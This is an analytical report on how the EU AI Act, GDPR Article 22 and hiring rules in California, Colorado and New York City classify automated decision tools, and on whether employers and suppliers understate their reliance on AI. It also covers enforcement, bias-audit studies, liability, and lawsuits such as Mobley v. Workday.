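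However, they shortened the entry. The European Parliament and Council of the EU deleted two items from the list of what a provider must submit. One was a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and the other was the list of countries where it is available. The entry still includes the intended purpose and the condition the provider relies on. A journalist or a rival will therefore be able to see that a supplier calls its tool preparatory, but not why. (Providers of certain systems for policing, migration and border control register in a section that the public can't see.)

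Under the new timetable, systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the test applies to each type and model of system. A supplier that releases a CV-ranking tool before December 2027 would therefore have an incentive to call every later update minor. If the system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

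### The price of misclassification

Market surveillance authorities can examine a system that its provider has declared exempt from the high-risk rules, and can order the provider to comply with them. If they find that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent those rules, they can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request can lead to a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

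Whether a provider is fined for misclassifying a high-risk system depends on its intent. Under Article 80 of the AI Act, a provider that misread the rules in good faith gets time to correct the mistake and is fined only if it doesn't. Bad faith is hardest to prove in borderline cases, where a provider can plausibly say it misunderstood a legal phrase that courts haven't yet interpreted.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, and the Digital Omnibus extended this treatment to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. For a supplier with 500 staff and a turnover of €100 million, this cut the maximum fine from €15 million to €3 million. If high-risk status would cost that supplier €300,000, the detection rate needed to make understatement unprofitable rose from 2% to 10%. For a supplier with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum fine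 is €300,000, so a fine alone could not make an understatement that saves €300,000 unprofitable, even if detection were certain.

These sums probably overstate the temptation for small suppliers. The Omnibus also lets all of them run a simpler quality management system, which lowers the cost they would avoid. An order to withdraw or rebuild its main product could hurt a small company much more than the fine.

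### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the system's logic.

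Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Taken literally, that word would let an organization avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on every recommendation. European data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines, which require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice made automated-decision duties even harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always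 led lenders to refuse a consumer loan.

The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the lender would owe the applicant an explanation without knowing how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which does know, would owe her none.

The court considered how much weight the score carried, not just who had formal authority over the decision. Its judgment also introduces another verbal threshold. An agency in SCHUFA's position now has a reason to get lenders to declare that the score is only one factor among several, and lenders have a reason to agree if they want to keep buying it. Lenders' override records would show whether the declaration was true. The dispute in court was about which company's act counted as the decision. SCHUFA's argument was not itself underreporting, because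 the company was open about selling scores to lenders.

Article 22 nearly changed in substance, and still could. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to allow solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, even where a human could have made the same decision. Under that proposal, a lender would have less reason to keep a nominal reviewer or to exaggerate what the reviewer did. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

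Member states announced their agreed position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position's changes to the GDPR and does not mention Article 22. Negotiations will begin only when Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Until they finish, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand.

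### One CV-ranking tool under both laws

An employer receives 500 applications for a job. A tool bought from a supplier scores each CV out of 100 against the job description and ranks the applicants. Recruiters open the top 40 applications and invite ten people to interview. The remaining 460 applicants, whose applications nobody has read, get a standard rejection. The supplier's brochure says that the tool "helps recruiters organise applications, while people make every decision".

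Under the AI Act, the tool falls within Annex III because it analyses job applications and evaluates candidates. The European Commission gives a very similar tool as an example of a high-risk system, and the recruiters in that example are free to override it. The tool meets none of the four conditions for an exemption, because its score is more than procedural, no human assessment comes first, it doesn't check past decisions, and it evaluates specific cases. Even if it met one, it would not be exempt, because it uses personal data to judge people's suitability for work, which is profiling. The supplier would face the full duties from December 2027, unless it had put the tool on the market before then and left the design largely unchanged.

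The GDPR analysis differs between applicants. For the 460, the software effectively made the decision. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. The employer could argue that automatic shortlisting was necessary for a contract. The data protection authorities accept that this may be true for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but the argument is harder to make with 500. Article 22 probably doesn't apply to the 30 whom recruiters read about and turned down, if the recruiters formed their own view.

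Under SCHUFA, the supplier might also be responsible. But the agency in that case compiled scores for its own business, whereas many software suppliers process data only on the employer's instructions. In that arrangement, the employer would normally remain responsible.

The answers change with the design of the tool and the way recruiters use it:

| What the tool does | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 |
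|---|---|---|
| Puts degrees and dates from CVs into a searchable database | Exempt, but the supplier must register it | Does not apply: recruiters decide |
| Confirms professional licences and passes problems to staff | Exempt, but the supplier must register it | Does not apply, unless "not confirmed" leads to automatic rejection |
| Ranks all 500 applicants; recruiters open 40 | High-risk | Applies to the 460 |
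| Ranks all 500 applicants; recruiters first read and assess every CV | High-risk | Probably does not apply |
| Extracts, matches and drafts rejections in three separate modules | High-risk as a whole | Depends on whether a recruiter really reviews each case |

The third and fourth rows use the same software. Careful reading by recruiters takes the employer outside Article 22 of the GDPR but does not change the tool's status under the AI Act. An employer can therefore comply with the GDPR by giving its staff more time to read, which would actually reduce reliance on the tool, or it can merely claim that they have that time. The supplier can avoid high-risk status only by changing what the tool does or misdescribing it.

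Some tools are harder to classify. The Commission's draft exempts software that organises CVs in a searchable database, although it calls this a narrow procedural task and cites the condition for preparatory tasks. If the search function lists the "best matches" first, it looks much more like ranking. A language model that condenses each CV to three sentences doesn't score candidates, but its summary determines which facts a busy recruiter sees. The Commission treats purely descriptive analysis as preparatory, but not "competence profiles that condition shortlisting". A summary that begins "experienced manager with a two-year gap in employment" could fit either description.

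### A loophole or relief for trivial tools

During negotiations over the AI Act in 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations called the exemption a dangerous loophole because it lets the company with the most to gain decide whether the rules apply. Some of their concern still applies to the final design. The conditions are qualitative, a provider needs to meet only one, and a provider that misjudges them in good faith faces no immediate fine. Outsiders will also find it harder to spot weak reasoning because the register no longer includes a summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption.

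The case for the exemption is that Annex III covers whole activities, and many tools used in them do nothing important. The Commission's examples from recruitment include software that schedules interviews and sends emails acknowledging applications. If a scheduling tool needed a €193,000 quality management system, its supplier might withdraw it or stop selling to recruiters, and applicants would be no safer. The exemption also means that authorities don't have to supervise such tools. It would be less necessary if the list of high-risk uses were narrower, and the Commission already considers some harmless products to be outside Annex III, such as one that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements.

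Both arguments have merit, but they mostly concern different products. If national authorities and courts adopt the Commission's reading, the profiling rule should make the exemption of little use to suppliers of tools that openly score or rank people. The exemption would still cover the calendar tool. The risk of evasion is greatest for products in between, such as summarisers and search tools, which can influence a decision without assessing anyone. Suppliers could also most easily make an honest mistake about these products.

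A supplier that claims the exemption has to put on record its name and the condition it relies on. A supplier that wants to avoid scrutiny might therefore do better not to claim it, and instead say that its product is a general writing and search assistant with no recruitment purpose. It would then have nothing to register and no assessment to write. The Commission's rule on sales material should catch a supplier that says this while marketing to recruiters, but only if somebody compares its sales material with its stated purpose.

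It is not yet known whether companies will understate their systems' roles to escape the AI Act, because the relevant duties do not yet apply. Once they do, investigators will be able to compare a supplier's register entry with its brochures, and an authority will be able to demand the full assessment. A large number of exemptions would not by itself indicate evasion, since every honest supplier of interview-scheduling software also has to register.

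## Scope rules in California, Colorado and New York City, and how employers responded

The AI Act classifies a hiring tool mainly by its supplier's stated purpose, whereas the rules in California, Colorado and New York City depend on how an employer uses the tool. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties to applicants. All three places set scope thresholds and leave employers to judge initially whether their tools meet them. The main duties in California and Colorado start on 1 January 2027. New York City's law has applied since July 2023, so it provides the first evidence of how employers respond.

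### Three tests of AI's part in a decision

The California Privacy Protection Agency regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) under the state's consumer privacy act. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition, which covers technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement". A reviewer's involvement counts only if that person does all of the following:

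- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

An employer that uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in hiring must notify applicants beforehand, explain the tool's logic to those who ask, and carry out a risk assessment. It must also let applicants opt out, with exceptions for some hiring decisions.

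Colorado's test is broader. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an organization uses ADMT to "materially influence" a decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical and incidental uses don't count. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool and, if it rejects someone, explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

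New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Employers using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

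Colorado's test comes closest to measuring reliance because it depends on whether the AI affects outcomes. California's test depends on what the reviewer does. If recruiters study every file and still follow the score 98% of the time, the California rules do not cover their employer, no matter how many outcomes the score changed. New York City's test depends on the weight an employer assigns to the score, which may differ from the score's actual weight in decisions.

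### The CV-ranking tool under each test

The employer described earlier ranks 500 applicants with a vendor's tool, opens the top 40 applications and rejects the other 460 unread. All three laws would cover this, because no human is involved in the 460 rejections, the employer relies on the ranking alone, and the ranking affects the outcome.

Suppose the employer now asks recruiters to read the other 460 CVs alongside their scores, which takes 23 hours at three minutes per CV. If the recruiters understand the score and can depart from it, the tool falls outside California's definition. Colorado's law still applies as long as the score affects who gets an interview. Whether New York City's law applies depends on how the employer weighs the score against everything else.

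The employer could also have a recruiter spend ten seconds on each application, which takes about 77 minutes. This nominal review should fail California's test, because nobody can analyse a CV and a score in ten seconds. The faster arrangement saves almost 22 hours of work per vacancy, and an applicant can't tell the two apart because "a recruiter reviews every application" describes both.

| How the employer uses the tool | California | Colorado | New York City |
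|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters open 40 applications and reject 460 unread | Covered for the 460 | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter approves each score without reading the CV | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiters read every CV; the score counts for 40%, experience 30%, education 30% | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiters read every CV; the score counts for 30%, experience 40%, education 30% | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
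| The tool summarises CVs without scoring them; recruiters read both and decide | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

Of the three, California's test is the easiest to escape by adding a human reviewer. Colorado treats human review as a remedy for rejected applicants, not as a way out of the law. It also defines that review more strictly than California does, requiring the reviewer to have training, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". An employer whose reviewers fell short would be breaking the law, but this would not affect whether the law applied.

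Employers can also easily escape New York City's test without hiring anyone. The law doesn't cover an employer that gives the score 49% of the weight and a recruiter's "overall impression" 51%. It does cover one that gives the score 10% and ten other criteria 9% each, although the score probably matters much less there. If the recruiter sees the score first, it may strongly influence her impression, so its true weight could be well above 49%.

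The weak point in Colorado's law is that its coverage depends on the type of output. It excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. It also excludes narrow procedural tasks, much as the AI Act does. An employer could switch off the visible score and have a language model write summaries instead. The exclusion should not apply to summaries containing an inference that materially influences the decision, but this leaves much the same borderline cases as the AI Act. The state's attorney general may issue rules clarifying "materially influence", including presumptions and objective indicators. A presumption that any ranking of applicants materially influences the outcome would settle many cases, though not those involving summaries.

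Enforcement in Colorado may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature allotted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post to the work for 2026–27. Until 2030, the office must usually give a violator 60 days to fix the violation before suing, unless it was knowing or repeated. An employer whose understatement could pass for an honest misreading would therefore risk little more than having to comply from then on. The duty to keep records for three years also applies only to employers that use a covered tool, so an employer that wrongly decides its tool isn't covered may have no records that show the error, as with the AI Act's logs.

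The same legislation also gave employers less reason to understate their tools' role, because it left them fewer duties to escape. It replaced a 2024 act on "high-risk" AI systems. According to Holland & Knight (2026), that act had drawn an executive order from President Trump and a lawsuit from an AI developer, which the US Department of Justice joined. The law firm ZwillGen says the new act drops the earlier governance requirements and the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, though existing discrimination law still applies.

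### How California narrowed its definition

The California agency's first formal proposal, in November 2024, would have covered far more. Reed and Favagehi's comparison of the two texts shows that it included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making. The proposal could have covered a score that recruiters weighed heavily, even if they made the final choice.

Business groups objected. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that the right to opt out must cover only decisions made without human involvement. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom and some lawmakers also pressed the agency to scale back the rules. The Times of San Diego reported that businesses and their representatives had submitted 90% of the comments on the draft before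 the agency held listening sessions around the state.

In May 2025 the agency changed "facilitate" to "replace" and added the three-part test of human involvement. Its board adopted the rules unanimously that July. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) reports that consumer and labor groups criticized them. The agency also dropped a requirement to notify people after an adverse decision, which Colorado's law includes.

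The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says the agency made the change to focus on a higher-risk use of the technology, simplify the rules for businesses, and bring them closer to those elsewhere. The agency left open the possibility of revising the rules later. When they passed, board member Alastair Mactaggart also said that "nothing is written in stone" (IAPP, *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*).

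Critics thought the new wording would make the rules easy to evade. Supporters of stronger rules told Johnson (*CA eases AI rules after pressure from tech giants*) that employers could opt out by claiming that an algorithm only advises people. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises public comments and the agency's replies, includes several similar objections. Some commenters feared that a human's "glancing involvement" would be enough to avoid the rules, and said businesses had already got around New York City's law this way. Others cited automation bias and asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority.

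The agency replied that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage", because using ADMT without meeting the duties would break the law whatever the business called it. It declined to add the words about time and resources because analysing an output already requires both. It also refused a request to loosen the rule so that reviewers need only be equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate" rather than check each result.

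The agency has the stronger argument about what the rule means, because someone who clicks "approve" 460 times hasn't analysed anything. The critics' worry is more about detection. An employer decides privately whether its reviewers pass the test. If it decides they do, applicants get no notice and have no reason to complain. The agency can demand a full risk assessment within 30 days, but it dropped a plan to collect abridged versions routinely. An employer that considers its tool outside the definition may not have written an assessment at all.

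Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, tells readers that an organization can use these technologies without meeting the definition, "and thus avoid the burdensome compliance activities". This is ordinary legal advice, and an employer that follows it by giving recruiters 23 hours to read CVs has changed its conduct as well as its legal status. The advice doesn't show that any employer will misdescribe its review.

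### What 155 students found in New York City

The best evidence on employers' behavior comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to look for bias audits and candidate notices as a job seeker would. Each student searched an employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. They searched in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect.

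| | Employers checked | Audit reports found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The students might have missed some notices, because they did not apply for jobs and employers may send the notice by email or post. Published documents were also hard to find, and some were in website footers or careers FAQs, among diversity statements and other legal notices. But the researchers drew their sample partly from employers already known to have posted an audit, which would tend to raise the count. Most of the other employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the figures are weak evidence about other kinds of employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff.

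A low count of published audits does not establish that employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an observer cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law or is not covered by it. If only the 14 employers with published audits and open jobs in the city used covered tools, then every covered employer among the 267 had published its audit. If half of the 267 used covered tools, only about one in ten of those employers had published an audit. The students' results fit both possibilities equally well, and nothing on an employer's website would show which is true.

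An applicant faces the same problem. The city relies mainly on complaints, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report an employer that used a tool without meeting its duties. But an applicant who received no notice may not know that the employer used a tool, and is even less likely to know that the tool's score counted for 40% of the decision. The unravelling argument requires silence to raise suspicion, but it would not do so here, because employers that use no AI are silent too.

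The researchers also worked with Consumer Reports to email employers and ask what the researchers had missed. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied an audit. Nobody checked the 23 claims against the employers' scoring methods, and employers that chose to reply may differ from those that didn't.

Several employers told applicants that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools. This may well have been true, but the law also covers employers that give a tool's score more weight than any other criterion. These employers may have misunderstood the test or hoped that applicants would misunderstand it. Another employer posted a bias audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not really covered. It still gave the public what the law required, so the disclaimer alone is poor evidence of concealment.

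### Why a lawyer might advise silence

An employer that knows its tool is covered may still prefer not to publish its bias audit. The audit reports impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination, although a low ratio doesn't prove it.

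Local Law 144 requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum, and it can't protect them from federal regulators or private plaintiffs who read the ratios. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore judge it safer to break the city's law than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit. City fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The total could be higher because the law does not specify whether each applicant, job posting or system counts as a separate violation.

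Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a ratio of 0.7 would raise the chance of a $5 million judgment by five percentage points. The expected cost of publishing would be $250,000. If the fine for not publishing is $547,500, not publishing costs less unless the city has at least a 46% chance of catching the employer. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the city when their study appeared, so the actual chance was probably far lower.

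The published audits fit this explanation, as only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, people in the auditing industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would score below 0.8. Employers may have withheld bad results, but they could also have stopped using tools that performed badly. Auditors were also allowed to leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, which led them to omit a fifth of the ratios.

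Several audit firms told the interviewers that clients had paid for audits of covered systems and then declined to post them. If that is right, those clients knew the law applied and kept the public from learning that they used the tools. The clients are anonymous and the account is second-hand, but it is more direct evidence because it concerns what employers did, not just what they stood to gain. In a separate case, an employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not reply to the researchers, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York City.

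Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found more than the earlier search had, with 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms. This confirms that publication remained rare among large companies more than a year after the law took effect, but how many employers should have published is still uncertain.

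### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. City staff had examined bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The city had not used its own formal workbook for its checks or consulted its technology office.

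When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results, so they don't show that 17 employers hid their use of AI. The 32 companies had come to the city's attention because Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had listed them as having published audits. The group therefore excluded any employer that published nothing because it considered its tool outside the law. The Comptroller's findings are strong evidence that the city would miss an employer's understatement of its AI use, but very weak evidence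 of how many employers understated it.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, however, report that the Comptroller found proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The city cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the city depended on applicants to notice violations and most test complaints went missing.

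The city agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could help inspectors learn how much weight a score carries. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. A company that has disclosed nothing is therefore still unlikely to be investigated, though any investigation that does happen may involve harder questions.

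New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which is separate from the duties in Local Law 144. In Illinois, amendments that took effect in January 2026 prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

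### Other reasons an employer might publish nothing

Many silent employers may be outside the law. Some use no AI to assess applicants, and others use tools that schedule interviews or summarise CVs. The law also doesn't cover an employer that uses a score as one modest factor among several, and the 23 employers that said the law didn't apply to them may all have been right. This is probably the most common innocent explanation, because the city wrote its test narrowly, but an employer hiding its reliance on AI would give the same explanation.

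Ignorance of the law is a more plausible explanation for a small firm that switched on a ranking feature in its recruitment software than for the employers in the student study, many of which were large enough to recruit graduates nationally and would have had lawyers. The Comptroller found that the city had done little to inform employers. Some employers that did know about the law in late 2023 may have been waiting for an auditor, since the auditing industry was new.

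Other employers gave up the tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some to avoid them even without enforcement. One company in the Consumer Reports survey said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. If so, its silence about AI in hiring there was accurate. In these cases the law may have worked as intended, by making employers ask whether they needed the software.

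Public documents don't show how many employers fall into each group. An inspector could learn more by sampling silent employers and asking each for its software contracts, its scoring sheets and a record of which applicants recruiters advanced against the tool's ranking. The inspector could easily clear an employer with no contract for such a tool. The inspector would have reason to question an employer that claimed to give the score 30% of the weight but whose recruiters almost never interviewed a low-scoring applicant, though the recruiters might simply have agreed with the tool.

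Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, regardless of how the employer claims to use it, and that employers file their audits in a common repository. Employers could then no longer avoid coverage by rewriting their weights or adding a reviewer. But an employer whose recruiters really do ignore the score would still have to pay for an audit or turn the score off.

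## Legal liability and insurance

Some New York City employers may have withheld their bias audits because they feared handing evidence to people suing them for discrimination. An organization might also understate its use of AI because it thinks using the software makes it liable, or because its insurance might not pay for harm involving AI. These fears rest on different legal rules but often arise in the same lawsuit, because a plaintiff who blames the software needs the defendant's records to prove it.

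### Why AI can make a lawsuit bigger

An employer that rejects people because of their race breaks US law whether a recruiter or a program makes the decision. Using AI doesn't usually create a new kind of liability, but it can change how many people are able to sue together.

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, applicants can challenge a neutral-looking practice that screens out a protected group at a much higher rate, even if nobody intended that effect. To sue as a class, they must raise a question that has the same answer for all of them. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a proposed class of about 1.5 million women, largely because local managers had used their own discretion over pay and promotion. Software that scores every applicant the same way could provide the common answer those women lacked. An employer is therefore safer from class actions if its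 recruiters made the decisions one by one.

An organization can face much larger claims when rejected applicants sue as a class. Suppose 100,000 applicants each have a claim worth $3,000, and an individual lawsuit costs $50,000. Nobody would sue alone, but a class could demand $300 million.

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*), but private plaintiffs can still use it. An employer may also win without a court deciding whether it used AI, as Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) observed in two recent cases in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*. They add that such a case can still raise questions about how the employer actually screened people.

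### How a human signatory absorbs blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She uses it for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had not been watching the road and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for failing to guard against the inattention that tends to set in when a person monitors automation.

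Crootof and colleagues explain how the law encourages organizations to have a person decide whether to accept an AI's suggestion. If a diagnostic program suggests the wrong diagnosis and a physician accepts it, the physician is more likely to be liable than the developer, although the law is unsettled. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid products that diagnose on their own. IDx-DR does diagnose eye disease on its own, so its maker carries malpractice insurance.

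A human in the loop can also spare a developer from regulation. US law generally doesn't treat software as a medical device if it supports a clinician who can independently review the basis for its advice. Duke University's team worked with officials to make sure Sepsis Watch, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, qualified as decision support. None of these incentives requires the human to be effective. Crootof and colleagues point out that nominal control can be enough to justify blaming someone who had little power over the outcome.

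*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how having a human in the loop can also shield AI developers from liability. Companies sued over defective products have long blamed human error, and a human in the loop gives them more opportunities to do so. Some also use contracts to make customers responsible for supervising AI that they can't understand. Tschider would move liability to the people outside the loop who design, train and test the system.

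Having a person sign off on AI-driven decisions protects the software supplier more than the organization making them, because the supplier can blame someone who works for another organization. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so an insurer can't escape liability by blaming a doctor it employs. But the doctor's signature lets the insurer argue that it made thousands of separate medical judgments, which are harder to challenge together than one automated policy.

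### When nominal review is itself negligent

A signature can also create liability. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and a reviewer who signed without opening the file may not have. Her employer may have been negligent too, if it gave her two minutes for a job that takes twenty.

Courts have already applied this reasoning to lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge said that using AI for help was not inherently improper, but he fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had failed to check the work and then defended it.

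Made-up cases are easy to spot, but someone refused a benefit usually has to show that a proper review would have changed the result. At the hypothetical claims agency, 15% of outcomes would have been different without the AI. If that rate also held for refusals, a claimant who proved only that the review was nominal would have shown a 15% chance that she lost out because of it. The standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", so she would also need evidence about her own file.

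A plaintiff may find it easier to bring a claim if the organization promised that a human would decide. The plaintiff can then use the organization's own description of its process against it, as happened to an American health insurer.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour.

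In a November 2026 brief, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A spokesperson told ITPro that customers keep full control of hiring (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). But Mobley's complaint quotes Workday's website as offering to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

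The two accounts could both be true. If an employer tells the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the software rejects the application but the employer made the decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools go beyond applying such rules and use their own methods to recommend some candidates and reject others.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that this allegation, if true, could make Workday liable as an agent of the employers. Under her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a supplier cannot easily avoid liability by calling its product a tool, because liability under discrimination law depends on the function an employer has delegated. She saw no basis for treating software differently from a person reading CVs in an office. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical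 supplier that secretly designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, nobody would be liable in such a case. She rejected Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, so Lin did not find that Workday's software rejected anyone. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argued in January 2026 that the age law gives applicants no disparate-impact claim, as HR Dive reported, but Lin let the case continue. In June she allowed most of the California claims to go ahead. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* noted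 that she treated Workday as potentially liable for its own conduct, even where a customer would not be liable.

The plaintiffs then asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris, they argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court could decide once whether that logic discriminates. Workday's reply of 10 November 2026 follows the reasoning in *Wal-Mart*. Workday argues that the suit concerns three features, built by two companies, that each customer switches on and configures. Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, it says, so a court would have to examine agency job by job. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday also told the court that most customers have never used one of the features, which compares an applicant's skills with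 a job posting.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A comparison of interview rates would be more informative. Lin has not ruled on who made the decisions and will hear arguments on 9 March 2027.

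### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth is being sued over nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth's insurance arm covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of its doctors to end coverage. The company calls nH Predict a guide and has told the court that it is a "faulty premise" that the program makes coverage decisions.

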